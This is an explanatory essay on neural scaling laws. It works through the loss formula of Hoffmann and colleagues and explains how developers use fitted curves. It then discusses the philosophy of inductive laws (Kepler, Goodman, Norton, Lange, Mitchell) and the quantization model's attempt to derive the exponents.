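# Scaling-Law Forecasts of AI Capability: What Kind of Knowledge They Are and How Far They Can Be Extended

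## What a scaling-law forecast is and what it assumes

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's prediction error to the model's size, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain the formula by training a series of models of different sizes, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. A scaling-law forecast extends that curve to a model that nobody has trained yet. AI developers use such forecasts to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat, and many broader claims about what AI systems will be able to do in the coming years are based on them.

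Scaling-law forecasting is inductive. Models up to a certain size have followed a curve, and the forecaster infers that a larger model will follow it too. How far this inference holds depends first on which quantities the curve relates.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters (N) and its data by the number of training tokens (D).

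Loss (L) measures how badly a model predicts text that was not part of its training. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. The unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have had a loss of about 10.8. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures it in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

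Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens.

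Researchers plot loss against model size, data or compute on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from one million to ten million parameters is as long as the step from one billion to ten billion. This makes room for models that may differ in size by a factor of a million within a single study. More importantly, a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^k, becomes a straight line with slope k, because log y = log a + k·log x. Kaplan and colleagues found, for instance, that loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076 when neither data nor compute is the limiting factor, so each doubling of model size multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A straight line is easy to extend, but it can obscure how much larger the models must become, since each further 5% cut in loss requires another doubling.

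### The standard formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, expressed loss as the sum of three terms, and many later studies have adopted their form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training set become. Even an ideal predictor would have this much loss, because text is partly unpredictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that earlier words rarely determine what the next word will be.

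The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, because even the best text predictor that a model with N parameters can represent falls short of the ideal. The penalty for finite training is B/D^β, which reflects the limited number of learning steps the model has taken on a limited sample of text. The coefficients A and B set how large each penalty is, and the exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants together by fitting the formula to the losses of the models they had trained, using a method that limits the influence of outliers.

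The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, so neither resource can fully replace the other. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues reported the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, so the parameter term is 406.4 / 4,868, or 0.0835. Similarly, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,517, or 0.1632. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937.

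If both inputs increase tenfold, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, and the data penalty by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.91.

| Term | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 0 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.078 |
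| Total loss | 1.937 | 1.814 | 0.123 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.001 in the sums.)

About 63% of the fall in loss comes from the added data and 37% from the larger model. The data penalty has the smaller exponent, so it shrinks by a smaller proportion, but it was almost twice as large to begin with. Because the two penalties are added together, a model of unlimited size trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.853, which is worse than the 1.814 of the finite model with ten times the data.

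Compute grows with the product of N and D, so the larger run uses a hundred times as much, about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP compared with 5.9 × 10^23. The total loss falls by 6%, while the reducible loss falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. At the loss floor, it would be about 18%.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents that can be used to check the example. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the survey gives an exponent of about −0.154 for the reducible loss, so a hundredfold increase in compute should leave 49% of it. The example leaves 50% because it raises size and data in equal proportion, which is slightly different from the optimal division. The survey also reports that nearly all studies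 that fit a pure power law to the total loss, with no floor, find an exponent of about −0.05. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces total loss by 21%, compared with 6% in the example. Two formulas can fit the same small models fairly well and still give different predictions at larger scales.

Even the left-hand column of the table is an extrapolation, because Chinchilla had more parameters and was trained on more tokens than any model used in the fit. The largest of those models had a little over 16 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used about 500 billion tokens.

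### How the method developed

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data increases in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The study trained models on subsets of each dataset, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Error followed a power law in all four domains, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, and a better architecture tended to lower the whole curve without making it steeper. The study also divided the curve into three regions: one where there is too little data to do better than guessing, one where the power law holds, and one where irreducible error dominates. None of the real applications it tested had reached the last region. Its fits gave error as a function of data,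 and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) criticised them because they could not predict the performance of a model of a given size.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the range considerably, with language models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They reported power laws in parameters, data and compute, with the compute trend holding over eight orders of magnitude. They concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and increase its data only 1.8 times. Developers then trained very large models on fairly little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter.

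Hoffmann and colleagues studied a narrower range at larger scale, training more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of their disagreement with the earlier study to its use of one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which understated how well short runs could perform. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

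The result is good evidence that laboratories had been dividing their compute badly. It is a weaker test of the loss formula, because it rests on two large runs with nothing in between, and the two models also differed in smaller ways, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). The episode also matters for forecasting, because Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on smooth curves over many orders of magnitude and were still wrong by a wide margin.

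### How laboratories use the fits

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, and it has to choose the model's size and the length of training beforehand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as planning tools that developers fit to small experiments and use to decide how to spend the budget for the large run.

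OpenAI used the method to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not part of the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning is not feasible on a run of that size, so OpenAI built training methods that behave predictably across scales. It then fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate. This is about as demanding a test as a single forecast can provide, but the report withholds the model's size, training compute and dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

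Developers also use scaling-law fits to compare training methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models to evaluate a rebuilt training recipe. Meta reports that the new recipe matches the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Scaling up in steps keeps each extrapolation short. Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", and Fortune (2026) reported that each generation on the ladder validates the previous one before the company moves to a larger model.

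### The forecast as an argument

Public discussion is usually about larger claims than the final loss of a training run already under way. A forecast that AI systems will have a certain ability by a certain year starts from a fitted curve and adds five assumptions.

1. The curve is rightly fitted. The researchers have chosen a suitable formula, measured its inputs properly and estimated its constants well. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted relation between loss and compute varies with the range of compute and the training runs that one includes. The constants in the worked example are themselves in dispute since a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

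2. The curve continues beyond the data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend in theirs, yet they pointed out that it must level off eventually, because text is partly unpredictable. They even estimated where their own equations would begin to contradict one another: at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. No accepted theory marks the limit in advance. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes it as unclear why this kind of loss follows a power law at all.

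3. Lower loss brings better task performance. Few people outside a laboratory care about nats per token; they want to know whether a system can write a program or pass an examination. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success rate on groups of short programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and most of the forecasts came close. It left out the 15 hardest problems, however, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly at larger scale, a pattern known as emergence.

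4. Changes in the training regime leave the relation intact. A fit describes models that one team produced in one way. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, assumes that the model sees every piece of text once, whereas developers now often go over the same data several times. Much recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training and from extra computation while a model answers. Meta tracks these as separate axes, each with its own curve.

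5. Inputs grow as projected. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of one trillion parameters would make the best use of its compute at about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, some 220 times the compute of Gopher. Whether anyone supplies those quantities, and when, depends on money, chips, electricity and the stock of usable text. None of these appears in the formula.

When an assumption fails, the forecast can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If Meta's figures are right, anyone who extended the curve for its old recipe would have overestimated the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten or more. If the power law stopped holding earlier than assumed, the forecast would be too optimistic.

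### Predictions by scale and predictions by date

Not every forecast needs all five assumptions. A prediction by scale, such as "a model with this much compute will reach this loss", requires a sound fit, a curve that continues and a stable training regime, but it does not cover task performance or dates. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was of this kind. The company used the same training methods for the small models as for the large one, which largely kept the training regime stable, and it had already committed the compute. The forecast's success is therefore evidence about the first two assumptions, but little evidence about the link from loss to tasks or the growth of inputs.

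To predict when a model will reach a given level of capability, a forecaster must also estimate how quickly compute and data will grow and how efficiently developers will use them. Some forecasters leave out loss and plot capability directly against release dates, as with trends in time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans).

Scores on the MMLU benchmark provide an early example of a forecast that got the date wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2021 exercise in which 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. These predictions were human judgements and did not come from a scaling law. Gopher had already passed the 2022 figure with 60.0%, and Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure in a paper published in March 2022. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, so predicting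 compute perfectly would not have been enough to get the date right. The forecasters would also have had to anticipate that a laboratory would find a better way to divide the same compute between model size and training data.

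## Inductive laws, deductive laws and where scaling laws fall

A scaling-law forecast assumes that the curve continues beyond the data. This is its hardest assumption to check, because every measurement that supports the curve comes from within the range already observed. Philosophers of science have long studied inferences of this kind, mostly in connection with laws of nature. *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws* (Reutlinger and Unterhuber, 2014) describes the traditional view that a law of nature is a true empirical statement that holds everywhere and at all times, without exception. On this view, a law also supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

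Neural scaling laws all fall far short of this standard. Their constants change with the training text, and they describe artefacts that people have built for only a few years. But most useful generalisations in biology and economics fall short too, so this is only a weak objection to scaling laws. It matters more what supports a generalisation and how far that support extends.

### One law, two kinds of support

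The laws discussed here have the form "for every case in a certain domain, y = f(x)". Such a law is inductive if people accept it because it fits the cases they have observed. It could still be false even if all the observations are correct. A law is deductive if it follows by logic or mathematics from principles that people accept on other grounds, together with stated conditions. If the principles are true and the conditions hold, the law must hold too.

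The two definitions classify a law by the reasons for accepting it rather than by its content, so the same law can be inductive at one time and deductive later. Kepler's third law is the standard example. In 1619 Johannes Kepler announced that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. If the period T is in years and the distance a is in multiples of the earth's distance, then T = a^1.5, a power law like those in machine learning. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and 5.20^1.5 gives 11.9 years, its actual period. Kepler had data on six planets, the farthest about 25 times as distant as the nearest. He had no sound explanation of the exponent, and he could not tell from the data whether a seventh planet would obey the rule.

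Isaac Newton supplied the explanation in 1687. For a circular orbit, the derivation is short. The sun, of mass M, attracts a planet of mass m at distance r with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. A planet that circles once in time T needs an inward force of 4π²mr/T². Setting the two forces equal gives T² = 4π²r³/GM, so T grows as r^1.5. This exponent comes from the square in the law of gravitation. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead, T would grow as r². The constant 4π²/GM depends on the sun's mass, which is why Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different constant, set by Jupiter's mass.

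Newton's principles also show where Kepler's laws break down. A planet also pulls on the sun, so the exact formula has M + m in place of M, and Jupiter's period is about 0.05% shorter than Kepler's third law implies. The planets attract one another, so no orbit is a perfect ellipse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives the elliptical orbit as an example of a law that holds only when no other force of any size acts on the planet. Astronomers could calculate these departures in advance. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, they inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. With Kepler's laws alone, they would have known only that the laws were inexact.

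### What a derivation leaves open

A law derived from other laws is only as reliable as those premises. Astronomers accepted the inverse-square law on inductive evidence, because its consequences agreed with their observations of the moon, the tides, comets and falling bodies. Nobody knew then that the law had a limit. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers had established that Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. They looked for another unseen planet and found none. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, which meant that Newton's law was an approximation that becomes less accurate close to a massive body.

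Deducing a law therefore shifts the need for inductive support from the law to its premises. This is useful because, once Kepler's laws were derived from a principle supported by many independent kinds of evidence, the case for them no longer rested on a handful of planets. The derivation also gave astronomers a list of conditions to check. The same would apply to a scaling law derived from, say, an assumption about the statistics of text. A forecast for a particular model would be as reliable as that assumption is at the model's scale, and researchers would still have to find out whether the assumption holds there.

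### Hume, Goodman and a curve that bends later

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify induction without presupposing it. One inductive rule is that if every A so far has been B, the next A will be B. Logic does not establish this rule, because the next A could be different without contradiction. The rule's past success does not establish it either, because concluding that it will keep working applies the same rule. A forecaster who points out that earlier extrapolations of the loss curve succeeded has the same problem, since each success is one more fact about models that already exist.

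In 1955 Nelson Goodman raised a further problem, which arises even for people who accept induction. He defined a term, "grue", that applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain date, say 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the "grue" generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be blue. Goodman called a pattern projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect further ones. The problem is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

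Scaling laws have their own version. Suppose that the larger model in the earlier worked example, with 700 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.814, is the largest trained so far, and that the standard formula has fitted every model up to it. A rival curve could match the formula up to that model's 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP and then flatten. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss only as much as a 1.26-fold increase does under the standard formula. For a run with a hundred times more compute, again divided equally between model size and data, the standard formula predicts a loss of 1.752 and the rival predicts 1.806. The two curves are identical over the range of the existing data, so statistical methods that compare how well they fit the data cannot help to choose between them.

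Whether the rival has an arbitrary bend in it depends on how compute is measured. Goodman answered the matching objection about "grue" by arguing that simplicity depends on vocabulary. One can define an "adjusted compute" that equals ordinary compute up to the threshold and grows much more slowly after it. The rival is a smooth curve when plotted against adjusted compute, and the standard formula has a bend.

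This looks like a trick when applied to emeralds, since no one seriously expects them to be blue, but it is a more serious problem for scaling laws because adjusted compute could measure something real, such as the compute developers spend on text the model has not seen before. That amount would fall behind total compute once new text became scarce. A forecaster who prefers the simpler formula is assuming that total compute is the right quantity to plot.

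Goodman's own solution was to prefer entrenched terms, those that have featured in many successful predictions, as "green" has and "grue" has not. The record for parameters, tokens and compute is short, and it includes Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on how to divide compute as well as OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss. Even a long record of past use could not show where a scaling curve will bend.

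### Facts that license an induction

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that facts about a particular domain license the inductions that people make within it, and that there is no universal rule of induction. The same form of argument can therefore be sound in one domain and poor in another. A chemist can infer the melting point of a pure element from a few samples, but not that of wax, because waxes are mixtures and vary from batch to batch. Norton (2016), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who generalised about the crystals of radium chloride from the tiny quantity she had prepared. She could do so because mineralogists had already found that a given substance generally crystallises in one characteristic form.

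Norton claims that this dissolves Hume's problem because it leaves no general rule for Hume to question. An obvious objection is that the licensing facts also need support, and much of that support is inductive. Whether or not the theory answers Hume, it offers a practical way to judge how risky an induction is, by examining the evidence for the fact that licenses it.

A scaling law qualifies only if some fact about text, networks or training makes loss fall as a power of the inputs and remains true at the scale of the forecast. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (Beren, 2025) argues that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, provided that the architecture is flexible enough, though Beren calls himself "pretty uncertain" about this. For example, if text contains a few very common patterns and many increasingly rare ones, a larger model trained on more text could keep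 finding rarer patterns to learn. The curve would then continue until the supply of text with that structure ran out, after which the rival hypothesis, that the curve flattens, would be correct.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list several other candidate explanations for why loss follows a power law, including the number of dimensions along which the data really vary and the way networks store many features in a limited space. They add that the architecture and the optimiser may matter too, and that nobody yet knows the answer. By Norton's standard, then, the long-range forecast is licensed only if one of these candidates turns out to be right.

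Scaling forecasts are also a hard case for Norton's theory. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends it, accepts that the natural way to attack it is with an induction that seems rational even though nobody knows the relevant local facts. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss looks like such an induction, because the company had no theory of the exponent and the forecast was still accurate.

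A supporter of Norton can reply that OpenAI did know a relevant fact, namely that its training methods had behaved predictably on smaller models. This is a good reply, but that fact supports only extrapolation within OpenAI's own methods, not forecasts about models that others will train in other ways.

*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises a different objection, that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. Forecasters may agree about every known fact and still disagree about whether to trust the standard curve until it fails or to allow for a bend in advance. Norton's theory does not settle that disagreement, although a known mechanism would narrow it.

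### Relations that survive intervention

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask whether a generalisation is invariant rather than whether it is a law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their account, an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and affects other variables only through that change. A relation y = f(x) is minimally invariant if it holds for at least two values of x that interventions could bring about. "All golden spheres are less than a mile across" fails this test, even if it is true. Above this minimum, a relation is more invariant the wider the range of values over which it holds.

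Scaling laws pass the minimal test easily. Researchers set the number of parameters and training tokens themselves and measure the loss. Few laws outside physics and chemistry have been tested so directly. A biologist cannot enlarge a mouse to the size of a cow to measure its metabolism, and an economist can rarely set a price for a whole country. The scaling experiments are good evidence that more parameters and more data cause lower loss, which a trend over time could not establish on its own.

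However, the interventions have not always changed only one variable. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all runs, so changing the number of training tokens also changed how well the schedule suited the run. Interventions on compute are also ambiguous, because the loss depends on how a laboratory divides the compute between model size and data. A law relating loss to compute is therefore incomplete without a rule for that division.

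A relation tested over a wide range can still fail outside it. Hitchcock and Woodward use an equation for how a plant grows with water and fertiliser as an example of a relation with limited invariance. A botanist might confirm the equation with perfectly controlled experiments, but it would still be useless for a plant under a metre of water. To be invariant enough for forecasting, a scaling law would have to hold under interventions that nobody has carried out. Past interventions establish that the relation is causal, but not how far beyond the tested range it holds.

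### Other things being equal

Philosophers often treat the laws of biology, psychology and economics as holding *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The phrase covers two requirements, and scaling laws have both. The first is that everything outside the formula stays the same from one case to the next. A scaling law relates small models to large ones on the assumption that they share a data mixture, a tokeniser and an architecture. The second is that certain disturbances are absent, such as a numerical failure during training or test questions leaking into the training text.

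These clauses lead to a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange set out in 1993. Without a clause, the law is false, because some large models train badly and miss the curve. If the clause excludes anything that might interfere, the law amounts to the claim that loss follows the curve except when it does not, which seems trivially true.

Lange himself thinks scientists can escape the dilemma. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) imagines a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. A muddy track or an injured leg is a fair excuse for failure. But if the runner blames the race being held on the third Sunday in March, the claim has lost its meaning. "Other things being equal" has content as long as people share an understanding of which excuses count and can give reasons for accepting or rejecting a new one. John Earman and John Roberts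 object that scientists could quietly change that understanding to protect a law from awkward data. Lange answers that precisely worded laws carry the same risk.

Developers can use empty excuses to protect a scaling law from a failed forecast. A leaked test set is a fair excuse, because researchers know how it distorts the loss and can check for it. But "poor data quality" explains nothing if a developer mentions it only after a model has missed its forecast and the developer has no separate measure of quality.

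Lange also argues that a law need not be strictly true if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature. The scientists who accepted this law did not know that the size of molecules and the forces between them cause small departures from it. They knew only that it worked well enough under ordinary laboratory conditions.

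His most detailed example is a power law. Ecologists have proposed that the number of species S on an island grows with its area A as S = cA^z, where the constants c and z are specific to one group of species and one group of islands, such as the land birds of Indonesia. Larger islands tend to have more species because they support larger populations, which are less likely to die out, and because more stray animals reach them. A small island near the mainland may still have more species than a large remote one. The term for finite model size in the loss formula, A/N^α (where A is a constant, not an area), has the same form with a negative exponent, and its constants are also specific to one family of models and one kind of text.

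In Lange's view, such a relation must belong to a stable set of statements to be a law. A set is stable for a science if its members remain reliable under every supposition that is relevant to the science and consistent with the set. Ecologists want to know how species would have spread if a continent had not broken up. They do not study an Earth without a magnetic field, so the area law could fail there and still be a law of ecology. Lange leaves open whether it is one, because there may be too many influences on island life for any simple relation to be reliable enough.

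Whether a scaling law is stable in this sense depends on what it is used for. An engineer planning a training run wants to know what would happen if the model were twice as large or the dataset half as big, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. A well-tested scaling law can be stable for that purpose. Someone forecasting the next ten years of AI also has to consider new architectures, machine-generated training text and more reinforcement learning. The formula would have to stay reliable under all of these changes to be a law for that purpose, and a fit to one recipe is no evidence that it would.

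The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. For the 700-billion-parameter model in the worked example, an error of 1% in total loss is about 15% of the reducible loss, the only part that more inputs can remove.

### Kepler, Kleiber, Moore and laws by degree

*Dimensions of Scientific Law* (Mitchell, 2000) rejects the division of generalisations into laws and accidents. It argues that the differences between them, though large, are differences of degree, because every law of nature depends on conditions that could have been otherwise. Galileo's rate of free fall depends on the mass of the earth. Mendel's rule that half of an organism's reproductive cells carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other depends on a particular evolutionary history. At the far end of the scale is the statement that all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper, which anyone can make false by adding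 a coin of another metal.

She compares generalisations on several dimensions and develops three of them. Stability is how firmly the conditions behind a relation hold across space and time. Strength is how far a relation determines the outcome, from fixing it to only making it more likely. Abstraction is how much detail a generalisation leaves out. Stability matters most directly for forecasting, because the less stable the conditions are, the more someone has to know about them before applying the relation to a new case.

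Mitchell opens with Kleiber's law, which biologists call a law although many philosophers would not. It says that an animal's metabolic rate rises with its body mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. The law depends on features of animal bodies that could have evolved differently but have lasted for many millions of years. Individual species deviate from it, so it is weaker than Kepler's law. It is also highly abstract, since it ignores diet, shape and habitat. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the exponent from a model of the branching networks that carry blood and other supplies through a body, but biologists still dispute both the derivation and the exponent.

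Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It relates a quantity to the date, which nobody can change in an experiment. It depended partly on steady investment and on it being physically possible to make transistors smaller, and chip makers helped keep it true by planning around it. Open Forum's *Will bigger always mean better?* discusses Moore's law among other scaling ideas, and warns that some of them are only lines fitted to data, which fail far from the conditions in which they were measured.

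Neural scaling laws postdate Mitchell's paper, but her dimensions apply to them well.

| | Kepler's third law | Kleiber's law | Neural scaling laws | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Orbital period to distance | Metabolic rate to body mass | Loss to parameters, data or compute | Transistors per chip to date |
| Stability | Very high | High, while animal bodies keep their basic design | High within one training recipe, low across recipes | Low, because it needs investment and further miniaturisation |
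| Strength | Almost exact | An average, with scatter between species | Close fit for loss in well-run experiments | Approximate, over several decades |
| Abstraction | Ignores what the planet is made of | Ignores diet, shape and habitat | Ignores hardware and most details of the text | Ignores how the chip works |
| Derivation | Accepted | Proposed and disputed | Several proposed, none accepted | None |

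Scaling laws are hard to classify by stability. If someone repeated one of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs in fifty years with the same data and settings, the loss should be the same, because the arithmetic would not have changed. In this respect the relation resembles Kepler's law more than Moore's. But developers change their training recipes every year to beat the existing curve, so a forecast that applies the law to future models in general depends on what the industry decides to do, as forecasts from Moore's law did.

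Scaling laws are highly abstract, which helps to explain why researchers find similar curves in such different settings. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as "logical compute", a measure of the work a model requires that leaves out most details of how a laboratory carries it out. Two laboratories with different chips can therefore use the same law. However, the law does not predict how much money or electricity the work will take, and Lu holds that this practical burden also depends on the omitted details.

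### Laws or regularities

The strongest argument for calling scaling laws "laws" is historical. Simon and colleagues point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm began as empirical regularities and were explained only later. Within a family of architectures, the final loss of a complicated system depends in a simple way on three numbers, which Simon and colleagues take as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. Researchers are also better placed than Kepler was. They know the equations that govern every step of training and can record any quantity they like, so the obstacle to a theory is the system's complexity.

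The weakness of this argument is that it draws on a list of successes and leaves out failures such as the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets. The rule fitted the six known planets well, with one gap between Mars and Jupiter. Its predictions also held for two bodies discovered later. Uranus, found in 1781, was 19.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, where the rule gave 19.6, and the dwarf planet Ceres, found in 1801, was in the gap at the predicted distance of 2.8. But Neptune turned out to be at 30.1, where the rule gave 38.8. In 1801 a careful astronomer judging by predictions could have put the rule in the same class as Kepler's third law. Only the fact that Kepler's law had been derived from accepted principles, while the Titius–Bode rule had not, would have distinguished them.

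This gap is the basis for calling scaling laws regularities. In a 2024 podcast interview, which Willison (2024) quotes from a Bloomberg report, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the word "law" a misnomer: "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He added that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. His caution is consistent with the evidence, since the constants differ from one training recipe to another and nobody can say at what scale the curve will bend.

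Whether a scaling relation is called a "law" matters little to a laboratory about to train a somewhat larger model by a familiar method, since controlled experiments support the relation and the next run will soon test it. The word matters more for forecasts that reach across many orders of magnitude or across changes of method, where "law" suggests support that only a derivation could give. Just as the inverse-square law yields Kepler's exponent, such a derivation would have to predict exponents such as Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 and 0.28 from measured properties of the text and the network, before anyone had fitted a loss curve. It would also have to identify the conditions under which those exponents change. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents this way across realistic settings, though recent work has begun to move in that direction.

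## Attempts to derive scaling laws from theory

A full derivation of a scaling law would let a forecaster predict its exponents, the conditions under which they hold, and the scale at which the law ends. Theorists have published several derivations since 2020, most of which start from some pattern in the training data. None yet does all of this for a large language model.

### Skills that differ in frequency

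Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave one of the simplest derivations. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. For example, continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires addition, and continuing a conversation between two physicists requires some physics. They also assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that models acquire the most useful quanta first, so a larger scale means more quanta. Finally, they assume that the frequency with which quanta are needed follows a power law, with the kth most used quantum needed at a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

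Suppose that α is 0.4, so the frequencies fall as 1/k^1.4. About 32% of tokens then require the most used quantum, 12% the second, 1.3% the tenth and 0.05% the hundredth. Suppose also that each token requires only one quantum, and that the loss on a token is one unit if the model lacks that quantum and zero if it has it. The average loss then equals the share of tokens whose quantum the model lacks.

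| Quanta learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta reduces the loss to about 40% of its previous value, because 10^−0.4 is about 0.40. In general, if the terms of a series fall as 1/k^(α+1), the sum of the terms after the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. A power law in the frequencies therefore produces a power law in the loss, with an exponent smaller by one.

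To relate quanta to parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters can then hold ten times the quanta, so the exponent for model size is also 0.4. For data, they assume a model learns a quantum only after encountering it some minimum number of times. A quantum ten times further down the list is 25 times rarer (10^1.4), so learning ten times as many quanta takes 25 times as much data. The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1), or 0.29.

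This predicted relation between the two exponents can be checked without knowing the frequencies. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data, and they measured 0.28. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the losses behind those figures and obtained 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. This is inconsistent with the quantization model, in which the data exponent is always the smaller of the two. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too scattered to support or contradict the model.

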